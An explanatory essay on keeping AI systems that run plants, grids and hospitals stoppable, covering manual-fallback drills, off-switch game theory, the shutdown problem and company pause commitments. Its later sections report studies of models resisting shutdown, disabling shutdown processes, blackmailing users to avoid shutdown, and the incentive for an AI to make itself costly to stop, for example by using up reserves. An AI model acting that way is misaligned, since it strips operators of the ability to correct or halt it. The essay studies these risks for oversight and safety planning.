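Many emergency plans assume that staff will "switch to manual". A stricter rule would require a plant to show, before an AI takes control and regularly afterwards, that its staff can run the process without the AI for a set time, such as 72 hours. A test of that length would include several shift changes, so the plant couldn't pass by relying on one expert.

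The plant would first write down what triggers a return to manual control, such as corrupted sensor data, valves that swing back and forth after the AI's commands, or pressure close to the point where the safety system shuts the plant down. Operators also need to be able to act on a suspicion, for instance when the AI's advice conflicts with what they can see and hear.

Named people need the authority to act. The operator at the controls could disconnect the AI immediately, and the shift supervisor would decide how long it stays off. Security staff would investigate the AI but couldn't delay the operator's decision.

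The written procedure has to cover everything that disappears with the AI. Operators may still have their ordinary screens and alarms but lose the program that sorted hundreds of alarms by importance. If newer staff learned the normal valve settings from the AI's display, they need those settings on paper. Somebody from outside the team should watch the drill, because a manager who has promised savings from the AI has a reason to call a poor drill a success.

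### Running a drill

The simplest drill is a tabletop discussion in which staff explain what they would do if the AI failed. It costs little and can reveal a missing phone number or an unclear chain of command, but it can't show whether anyone can still control the process. A simulator can show that, and it can include dangerous faults. Only a live drill also tests the real valves, the staffing level and any forgotten connections.

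In a live drill, engineers disconnect all the AI's outputs, including any forecasts it sends to other programs, to avoid the mistake made in the brake test at Nantes. The AI keeps running so that it can take over again if the process crosses a limit the engineers set beforehand. Staff know the month of the drill but not the day. Some simulator sessions should copy La Porte and include an alarm whose obvious explanation is wrong.

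The observers should record:

- how long it takes before somebody notices that the AI has stopped
- how long the staff need to bring the process to a steady state, compared with the process safety time
- how far the process strays from its limits, and what errors people make
- how many of the staff have taken part in the past six months

Medical studies give some guidance on how often to repeat a drill. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skills in emergency airway management and defibrillation decline within four to six months of training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* found that emergency doctors performed rare procedures on children 15% worse after half a year, and no better than untrained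 colleagues after four years. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* found that beginners kept about 76% of their gain in speed after a year. Control-room skills may fade at a different rate, but a drill about every five months is a reasonable starting point.

That interval applies to each person, not to the plant as a whole. If a plant has five crews and holds a drill every two months, each crew gets a turn only every ten months. The plant would need to hold a drill every month to reach every crew within five months.

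Suppose a live drill costs $50,000 in fuel and staff time. Monthly live drills would then cost $600,000 a year. In the earlier example, cutting the rate of failed handovers from 10% to 1% saved about $1.8 million per interruption, or $360,000 a year if the AI stops once every five years, which is less than the drills would cost. The plant could instead hold three live drills a year and nine simulator sessions at $10,000 per session, for a total of $240,000. If one live drill in ten fails and each failure costs another $200,000, the average annual cost rises to $300,000.

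This leaves a small gain, but only if the drills work that well. If they cut the failure rate only to 5%, they save about $200,000 a year, which is less than they cost. The result changes if the plant gets even one doubtful alarm a year like the one in the earlier illustration, because stopping the AI at that alarm saves about $600,000 on average when the fallback is reliable.

### The cost to patients and customers

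The main objection to live drills is that some people get worse service so that staff can practice. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for two radiologists working without it. At those rates, a program that screens 100,000 women a year would find about three fewer cancers at screening if it turned the AI off for 2% of them.

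The harm from working without AI varies widely. When the experienced doctors in Norway worked without it, patients suffered no measurable harm. In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori noted that many observational studies had found no benefit from AI in colonoscopy. They added that trials may exaggerate its benefit if doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working alone. A hospital should therefore measure what its AI adds before assuming that a day without it harms patients.

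Hospitals can also avoid most of the harm by having doctors practice on recorded cases with known answers, or by having a radiologist read each mammogram alone and the AI check it before the patient gets the result. The second method protects patients but may make the staff look less skilled than they are. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support, presumably because they relied on it to catch what they missed.

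van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in one of the letters, argue that it can be sensible for doctors to practice some tasks less once a tool does them reliably, and to spend that attention on others. They want hospitals to protect the skills that matter when the tool fails or misleads, by scheduling regular work or simulation without AI and tracking performance with and without it separately.

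A live drill is also safer than the interruption it prepares for, because the AI still works and can resume control, extra staff are present, and the hospital or utility can choose a day without a storm or a full emergency room. If it considers even a drill too dangerous, it has learned that it can't safely lose its AI. It needs an automatic backup, more staff or a smaller role for the AI, and can use simulators in the meantime.

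### What would settle the question

A colonoscopy trial could randomly assign doctors to use AI always, never, or on four days out of five. After six months, the researchers would switch the AI off for everyone for a few weeks without announcing the date. Comparing the first days of this period with the last would show whether there is a loss of skill and whether it fades, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect. The third group would show whether practicing without AI one day a week prevents the loss.

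Such a trial needs about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as big as the Polish one. For a fall half that size, it needs about 3,400 per group, and more in practice, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar.

Plants could run a similar trial on simulators by randomly assigning some crews to practice monthly and others yearly. An unannounced test at the end would measure how quickly each crew steadied the process. If the yearly crews did as well as the monthly ones, plants could save most of the cost of drills. If even the monthly crews took longer than the process safety time, monthly practice wouldn't be enough, and the plant would need an automatic fallback.

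## Whether an AI system can make itself costlier to stop

When a plant's staff forget how to run it by hand, stopping the AI becomes more expensive, even though the AI has only done its job. An AI system could also raise the cost by its own actions, for instance by using up a reserve that the fallback needs. An operator who sees the cost rising may not know which has happened. The difference matters because practice and extra staff can make up for lost skill but would do little about a system that keeps finding new ways to make a stop expensive.

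### Dependence that nobody intended

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that AI can do catastrophic harm without any hostility. In one of their scenarios, institutions hand important decisions to AI, people gradually lose the ability to make those decisions, and eventually no one can realistically take them back. They add that delegation alone doesn't lead to this outcome, because people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Each step needs its own evidence, and they don't estimate how likely the whole sequence is.

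The early steps can happen in a single plant. In the earlier illustration, the doubtful alarm justified any stop that cost less than about $830,000. Suppose a stop costs $200,000 at first, and that cost grows by 30% a year as experienced staff leave and the AI runs the process closer to its limits. After five years a stop costs about $743,000, and operators should still stop the AI when the alarm sounds. After six years it costs about $965,000, so they should let the AI continue, even though the AI and the alarm haven't changed and nobody decided to give up the ability to stop.

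Each step managers take toward depending on the AI can be sensible if it saves more than it adds to the cost of interrupting the AI. But managers see the savings in every year's accounts, and they see the added cost only when somebody estimates it or has to stop the AI.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI system would have a reason to let a person switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can take it without giving the person a say, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure how good the action is.

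Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, and the person can tell which. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks first, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, 4 more than acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The person's choice gives the robot more information with no penalty for asking, which can't make a good decision-maker worse off.

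The result depends on the robot being uncertain whether the action is good. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking, and if it expects the person to make mistakes, it does better by acting at once. Sometimes it should act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

### Adding the cost of a stop

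In the original game, switching the robot off does no harm. As an illustration that isn't from the paper, suppose a stop does harm c. The person will then block the bad action only if c is less than 40, since otherwise the stop does at least as much harm as the action. If c is below 40, asking is worth 9 − 0.1c, which is 4 − 0.1c more than acting at once.

| Harm done by a stop (c) | Gain from asking | Gain if asking costs 2 | Human error rate that cancels the gain, if asking is free |
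|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 31% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 14% |
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 7% |
| 30 | 1 | −1 | 2.7% |
| 40 | 0 | −2 | 0% |

Asking usually delays the action and takes up an operator's attention. If this amounts to a loss of 2, the system stops asking once c passes 20. When c is between 20 and 40, an operator who learned that the action was bad would still want to stop it, but the system no longer gives them the chance.

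The last column applies to a person who makes the wrong choice equally often for good and bad actions. When a stop is harmless, asking is worthwhile even if the person is wrong 30% of the time. When a stop does 30 units of harm, even a 3% error rate is too high for asking to be worthwhile, mainly because each mistaken stop now loses the benefit of 10 and also does the harm of 30. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original model to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

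Operators may also look more error-prone than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who has to choose between options they can't compare. They may choose differently on different days, and a system that learns from their choices will mistake this for irrationality. A grid operator choosing between blacking out a district and trusting a suspect AI could easily be in that position. At c = 30, a few such reversals are enough to make asking the operator look pointless.

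A system that skips the question for these reasons is doing what is best for the person on average, if its numbers are right. It isn't defying anyone, but there is a danger that its numbers are wrong. If a stop really costs 5 but the system estimates 45, it will act without asking and give up a gain of 3.5.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes a similar point about systems that learn a person's values by watching them act. A system with a faulty model of those values has no incentive to follow a shutdown instruction, even though a faulty model is one of the main reasons to want a shutdown. In the paper's example, the person loses on average whatever they do. If the system instead has a fixed rule to obey the instruction, the person can gain.

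*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to a system that learns from rewards when to ask and when to act alone. That would spare operators many needless questions, but developers would have to set the rewards well. If they penalized each question too heavily, the system would probably ask too rarely.

### Who gains from an expensive stop

The robot in the off-switch game has no reason to make itself costlier to stop. Its goal is what is best for the person, so a higher c is a loss for it too. If asking is free, reducing c from 30 to 0 is worth 3, so the robot should be willing to spend up to 3 on achieving that, for example by preparing a better handover.

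The incentive reverses if the system's goal differs from the person's. Suppose the system gets 10 whenever the action goes ahead, whatever the action does to the person, and has to ask because it can't reach the switch. When stops are harmless, the person blocks one action in ten, so the system gets 9 on average. If c is above 40, the person never blocks an action and the system gets 10. The system would therefore give up as much as 1 to raise c above 40, which would reduce the person's average result from 9 to 5.

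Controls outside the AI, like those in a staged stop, can keep the AI away from the switch. But they may not prevent it from changing what happens to the process when someone uses the switch.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents with such preferences. Roughly, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers what follows a press will try to cause it. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference one way or the other. According to Thornley, such agents will often interfere with the button even when they must give up something else they value to do so.

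Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and its operators have a 30% chance of pressing the stop button. Its expected value is 8.2. If it can lower that chance to 10%, its expected value rises to 9.4. The calculation is the same whether the agent lowers the chance by breaking the button or by making a stop so costly that the operators hesitate to use the button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics but questions the assumption that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. An agent that gives weight to people's wishes would care whether it was evading a request. A shutdown request is also evidence of a problem, because people who urgently ask for one have probably seen something wrong. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting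 but drops it when told to.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that it would be hard to shut down an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. A utility has the more modest worry that its AI, though unwilling to harm anyone on purpose, could make a stop harder because it predicts that the stop would do more harm than good. Thorstad's point about information is also weaker when most stops respond to false alarms. In the earlier illustration, only about one alarm in twelve was real, so a system with this information would conclude that a request to stop was probably a mistake.

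### Learning from interruptions

An AI that keeps learning while it works can also learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on this problem. If operators repeatedly interrupt the AI during a task that would have earned it a reward, it may learn to prevent the interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button. It may also learn to seek interruptions, such as when it gets credit for what the fallback achieves.

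Whether an AI system learns to avoid interruption depends on how it learns. Suppose it can run a process fast or slowly. A slow run earns 8 and a fast run earns 10, but operators interrupt half of the fast runs, and an interrupted run earns only 2. The Sarsa algorithm learns from what actually happened next, so it values the fast setting at 6, the average of 10 and 2, and comes to choose the slow one. Q-learning calculates values as if the best available action will follow, so it values the fast setting at 10, the reward for an uninterrupted run, and keeps choosing it.

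Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't teach it to prevent or seek them. They proved that Q-learning already has this property and that a small change gives it to Sarsa. They also showed that an idealized learner with unlimited computing power can, in principle, be made safely interruptible.

This solves half of the problem for a process that is costly to interrupt. A learner that ignores interruptions has no reason to make them more costly, but also no reason to keep them from becoming so. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that systems designed to be indifferent to shutdown needn't preserve equipment that is useful only during a shutdown. In the utility's case, such a system might use up the reserve to save fuel. They describe a later version of the idea that gives a system a reason to prepare for a shutdown instruction, but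 not to keep the person giving it properly informed.

### A shutdown that does no harm

Carey and Everitt identify the loophole most directly. Even an AI that always obeys a shutdown instruction can avoid shutdown "by making itself indispensable", because a sensible person won't give the instruction if a stop would do more harm than letting the AI continue. To close the loophole, they require three things:

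- The system is obedient, so it shuts down whenever the person asks.
- It ensures that the person is vigilant, which means that they ask whenever they should expect a shutdown to be better than continuing.
- It is cautious, which means that shutting it down leaves the person no worse off, on average, than some neutral level.

They prove that a system which meets all three conditions leaves the person no worse off than the neutral level overall. The person asks for a stop when continuing looks worse than stopping, the system obeys, and the stop does no harm on average. If the person lets the system continue, they expect continuing to be at least as good as stopping.

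How demanding this standard is depends on the neutral level chosen. For a plant, a natural choice is how well the process would run if nobody had ever installed the AI. The system at ENEOS would probably meet that standard, because stopping it returns operators to their old way of working. A utility that had given up some of its reserve because of its AI would probably not meet it, because its conventional program could no longer run the grid as safely as before.

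Caution is also an average, so a system can count as cautious even if stopping it is occasionally disastrous. Suppose a stop leaves people better off by 1 on 99 days out of 100 and worse off by 50 on the other day. The average is still +0.49, so the system meets the condition. For a grid, it would be safer to apply the condition separately to quiet nights and evening peaks.

Carey and Everitt's definition is based on the system's behavior and its effects, so an operator can test whether a system meets it without knowing what happens inside the AI. For example, a drill can measure how much harm stopping the system does. But the definition requires constant supervision and a judgment about what counts as harm. It also allows some manipulation, as long as the system does enough good to make up for it.

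Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that once a person gives it, no amount of success at the task can make up for evading it. They show that a system can then be both useful and possible to shut down, but note that this priority is hard to teach from examples of people's choices.

Giving stop instructions absolute priority requires the AI to obey them, but doesn't determine what happens to the process it is running. If the instruction means "stop now", the AI must not take even 30 seconds to finish a handover, however much harm the handover would prevent. Operators of a power grid or an insulin pump would therefore need to include the handover in the instruction, or have a fallback that works without the AI.

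Another approach is to train an AI to have no preference between running for a long time and running for a short time. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues have done this in simple simulated worlds. He objects that such an AI performs worse whenever a longer run would be useful, because it chooses the short run about as often as the long one. The loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. He thinks this is a lot of performance to give up before anyone has shown how serious resistance to shutdown is.

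### What models have done in tests

The best-known results come from Schlatter and colleagues. According to Thorstad, the three most capable of the thirteen models they tested (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the user told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what appeared to be its main task. It stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that shutdown had priority. This eases the worry about a drive for self-preservation, but it is less reassuring for an AI that runs a physical process. Its operators do want it both to keep the process going and to stop when told, so they have to say in advance which matters more.

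More realistic tests have found lower rates of misbehavior. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 AI agents and found risky actions, such as deception or leaking private data, in 20.9% of cases. The rate was 15.8% when the agent faced shutdown or new restrictions. That figure covers several kinds of harmful action, so it isn't a rate of resisting shutdown.

One of their smaller results bears on interruption costs. An agent told that its situation was real gave more weight to delays and economic losses, and took risky actions in 21.25% of cases, compared with 18.75% when told that the situation was simulated. The difference is about ten cases in 400 and could be due to chance. If the effect is real, warning an AI about the harm delays cause could make it less careful about other harms.

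In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) found that ten models took a forbidden or questionable shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. The shortcuts included tampering with shutdown controls and taking resources without approval. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the models had no legitimate way to finish the task, the rate rose from about 2% to 18%.

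Telling the models that the task was critical didn't change the rate. This is the closest any of these studies came to varying how much harm a stop would do, but it is weak evidence. Both rates come from only four cases in 210 runs, so the study could easily have missed an increase of two percentage points. A task's importance is also different from the harm of stopping it, since stopping even a minor job midway can do great harm.

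*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) studied how seven recent models respond to requests to stop during software work. When the models could check that a request was genuine, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases on average, depending on the type of work. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop, and some gave unfinished work as the reason.

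When the models had no way to check requests, Fable 5's rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Models that obeyed more readily were also easier to fool with fake requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, while Fable 5 stopped for one. Both results support Perez's call for a way to verify stop commands.

Other studies show that more serious resistance is possible. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model it tested sometimes acted to protect itself or another model, for instance by disabling a shutdown process. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2025 models from several companies blackmailed a user in some tests to avoid shutdown, and describes four other failures, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These findings show what models can do under some conditions,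 but not how often they would do it in a control room.

None of these experiments varied how much harm stopping the AI would do. Biyani and colleagues varied the wording of the request, the task and the timing. They point out that an AI that manipulated its operator into never requesting a stop would score as fully compliant. An AI that made stopping too damaging to consider would also get this score.

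### An experiment on the cost of stopping

A direct test would use a simulated process and vary only how much harm stopping the AI would cause. In some runs a fallback would make stopping harmless, and in others stopping would cause a small loss or a blackout. The AI would be told accurately what to expect in every run. If it complied less often as the harm grew, the harm itself would be a cause of resistance. Researchers should also record delays and objections, since an AI that warns of a blackout and then obeys is doing what its operators need.

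Researchers would also have to watch what the AI does before anyone asks it to stop. It might let the reserve shrink, change the fallback's settings or leave its work in a state that nobody else can take over. An AI that is only trying to save fuel might reduce the reserve too, so they would need comparison runs of the same process with no possibility of a stop. Equal cuts to the reserve in both sets of runs would likely come from ordinary efficiency, while a larger cut when a stop was possible would probably be a response to that possibility.

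Such a test needs many runs because resistance is rare in the best recent models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in resistance from 2% to 5%, researchers would need almost 600 runs per group, nearly three times as many as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had. Each run should also last more than a few minutes, so that dependence has time to build up.

Plant operators can begin with a simpler measurement by estimating the interruption cost when they install an AI and again after each drill. They will then notice when the cost rises and can look for the cause in staffing, the process or the AI's own actions. Even before they find the cause, they can restore the reserve or limit what the AI may change, before it becomes too costly to stop.

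## Whether those who promise to stop a system would do it

A shutdown commitment is a promise or legal duty to stop an AI system when stated conditions are met. It becomes harder to keep as the system becomes costlier to stop. A drill can show that an operator is able to keep the commitment, but it is weaker evidence that the operator would choose to keep it in an emergency, when stopping the system may cost ten times as much as it did when the commitment was made.

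### A promise that is no longer worth keeping

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analyzed this problem in their 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best at the start but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. In one of the paper's examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. Once people have built houses there anyway, paying for dams is better than letting the houses flood. Builders can see this coming, so the announcement doesn't deter them, though a law against building there would.

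The same thing can happen to the utility in the earlier illustration. Letting its AI continue after a doubtful alarm costs $830,000 on average (8.3% of $10 million). When the utility installs the AI, a stop costs $200,000, so it sincerely promises to stop the AI at every such alarm. Some years later, the utility depends on the AI, and a stop costs $2 million. Keeping the promise now costs an average of $1.17 million more per alarm than letting the AI continue.

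The utility will therefore break its promise unless refusing to stop costs it at least another $1.17 million, for instance in fines or lost business. If the regulator would detect only half of the refusals, the fine would have to be twice as large. A fixed fine also becomes too small as the cost of a stop grows. If that cost starts at $200,000 and grows by 30% a year, as in the earlier example, the utility would keep its promise for six years with no fine and for nine years with a fine of $1.17 million.

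### Giving up the fallback

A utility that expects its regulator to give in also has less reason to stay ready for a stop. Suppose the utility gets two doubtful alarms a year, and that a fallback costs $1 million a year to maintain and keeps the cost of a stop at $200,000. Customers bear half the loss from a missed fault, and the utility pays for everything else.

| What the utility does | Yearly cost to the utility | Yearly cost to customers | Total |
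|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the fallback and stops at each alarm | $1.4 million | $0 | $1.4 million |
| Has no fallback and lets the AI continue | $0.83 million | $0.83 million | $1.66 million |
| Has no fallback and stops at each alarm | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |

Keeping the fallback is cheapest overall, but the utility saves $570,000 a year by giving it up, as long as nobody makes the utility stop the AI. Once the fallback is gone, the regulator can either insist on stops that cost $4 million a year or accept an expected loss of $1.66 million. A sensible regulator accepts the loss, and the utility gives up the fallback because it can predict this.

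The regulator's threat can work even if the utility isn't certain the regulator would carry it out. If the utility thinks there is at least an 18% chance that the regulator will insist on the stops, keeping the fallback is the cheaper choice. But customers also suffer in a blackout. If they bore half the cost of every stop, the threat would hurt the utility less, and the chance would have to be at least 32%.

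### Banks that are too big to fail

Governments have faced this problem with large banks for decades. They promise not to rescue a failing bank, but when one fails, its collapse could bring down others, so a rescue looks cheaper. Lenders who expect a rescue charge the bank less interest, which makes it easier for the bank to grow and take risks.

Since the financial crisis of 2008, the United States has required its largest banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, explaining how they could close without a public rescue. Regulators have sometimes been strict about these plans. In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rejected the plans of five of the eight most important US banks. Wells Fargo had still not fixed its plan that December, so the regulators barred it from creating new international banking units or buying non-bank companies. It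 satisfied them about four months later.

Authorities that plan for bank failures do not always follow through when a bank fails. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the US government protected all their deposits, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit. That same month, Swiss authorities set aside their resolution plan for Credit Suisse and arranged a state-supported takeover by its rival UBS. The Swiss finance minister said that carrying out the plan would have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, later concluded that the plan could have been carried out. If so, the Swiss authorities were able to follow the plan but unwilling to take the risk.

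The plans may still have helped, since banks that reorganized to satisfy regulators may have become less likely to fail. Wells Fargo's case also suggests enforcing commitments while a bank is healthy, because punishing Wells Fargo for a poor plan when it was healthy did little damage.

### How often people stop when they could

The AI incidents that Perez studied give a rough idea of how often people stop harmful systems. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 340 of those 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped it but didn't, and these are the most relevant to whether people would keep a promise to stop a system.

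Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents. For each incident, both read the same summary and up to eight news reports and answered questions that Perez had fixed beforehand. He settled some of their disagreements himself and the rest by preset rules. The models agreed in 80% of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Much of that agreement could have occurred by chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.46 and 0.32 respectively.

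The figure of 340 is the least reliable. In 273 of the incidents without a stop, the models disagreed on whether a stop had been available but unused or merely possible in principle. When no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available, so 340 is probably too high. Agreement between the models doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and reclassified five. The study doesn't record whether anyone had promised to stop the system, so it can't show how often people break such promises.

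Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organizations, the largest group, and only 32 were automatic technical cutoffs. In 2016, for example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after it began posting racist messages. But withdrawing an experimental chatbot does little harm to a large company, and no essential service depended on Tay.

Airline pilots provide a closer test of promises, because they have agreed in advance to break off a landing when the approach is unstable. They do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. The 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project behind that figure also found that about one in ten broken-off landings had a potentially hazardous outcome, so following the rule carries its own risk. Most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, and pilots learn from this that the rule is stricter than it needs to be. The project recommended more realistic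 criteria as well as better enforcement. An AI operator whose alarms are false eleven times out of twelve would similarly learn that its rule for stopping the system is too strict.

### Two withdrawals that met resistance

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The order gave agencies that relied on Claude, such as the Defense Department, six months to phase it out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military reportedly used Claude in the campaign through Maven, a Palantir targeting system.

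Supporters of staged stops would recommend a phase-out for a system in use. But the exception went to the department that depended on Claude most, even though the dispute was about how that department used it. When the government acted against Claude Fable 5 that June, it allowed no transition period, though the model had been public for only three days. A federal judge blocked the February order in late March, so the case doesn't clearly show whether the Defense Department would have met its deadline.

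In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to its manner. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by its own count, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

OpenAI's first withdrawal of GPT-4o wasn't a safety measure, and the company might have held firm if it had thought the model was dangerous. Still, it reversed the decision because users objected to losing a conversation partner, which is far less essential than a power supply. The second attempt succeeded after nearly everyone had moved to another model.

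### What AI companies now promise

AI companies' best-known commitments have been promises to pause. Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. According to PC Gamer, the policy stated that Anthropic's safety levels implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

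Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

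Under the new policy, Anthropic's promise to delay depends on its competitors and covers only models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether these conditions apply.

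Anthropic's promise to pause is an example of time inconsistency. The promise was easy to make in 2023, when the models that would require a pause were still some way off, and Anthropic withdrew it before having to act on it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer commitment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

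Anthropic's argument has some force, because a pause harms a company less if its competitors pause too, so a promise that depends on them may be easier to keep. But Anthropic judges whether the conditions are met, and its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. Anthropic has to publish a change only by the day it takes effect, so people who relied on the old version may get no advance notice.

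For an operator that already depends on a model, these documents' promises about models in use matter most. Anthropic commits to publishing a report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. The reports give the company a regular occasion to reconsider a running model, but the policy doesn't specify what risk would make it withdraw one, or how.

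OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" level for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't say how certain the company has to be that its safeguards work.

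Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives only one response to unacceptable risk, which is to withhold the model from release. A review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the framework as an improvement on the previous version but says it still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

None of the three companies promises to withdraw a model from customers under stated conditions. This makes them less likely to cut off a hospital or utility to keep a promise. But it also leaves the hospital or utility unable to plan for a withdrawal, because it doesn't know what would trigger one or how much notice it would get.

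### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

OpenAI had to decide how to apply its own framework in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first worrying test results from the unreleased model Astra. It described its response in three posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

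| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, and resumed them case by case; paused some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical level for Astra; paused Astra activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements |
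| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold and that many Astra activities were still paused |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release |

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A pause that sets back a developer's own work is better evidence that it is willing to stop a system than a statement of principle. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's delay may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

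It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its written promise, which requires a halt only until new security standards exist. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, but it called the model Critical only on September 1, after it had set new security requirements. Because OpenAI decided both when the model crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were sufficient, it could meet the promise's terms without halting development completely.

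OpenAI also had a reason to resume. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of AI for defending against hackers as a critical revenue stream. OpenAI's stated reasons were that it needed time to bring monitoring, alignment and security up to the level these models required, and that such models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. By its account, releasing Astra with restrictions also serves safety. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the restrictions will also block some legitimate defensive work.

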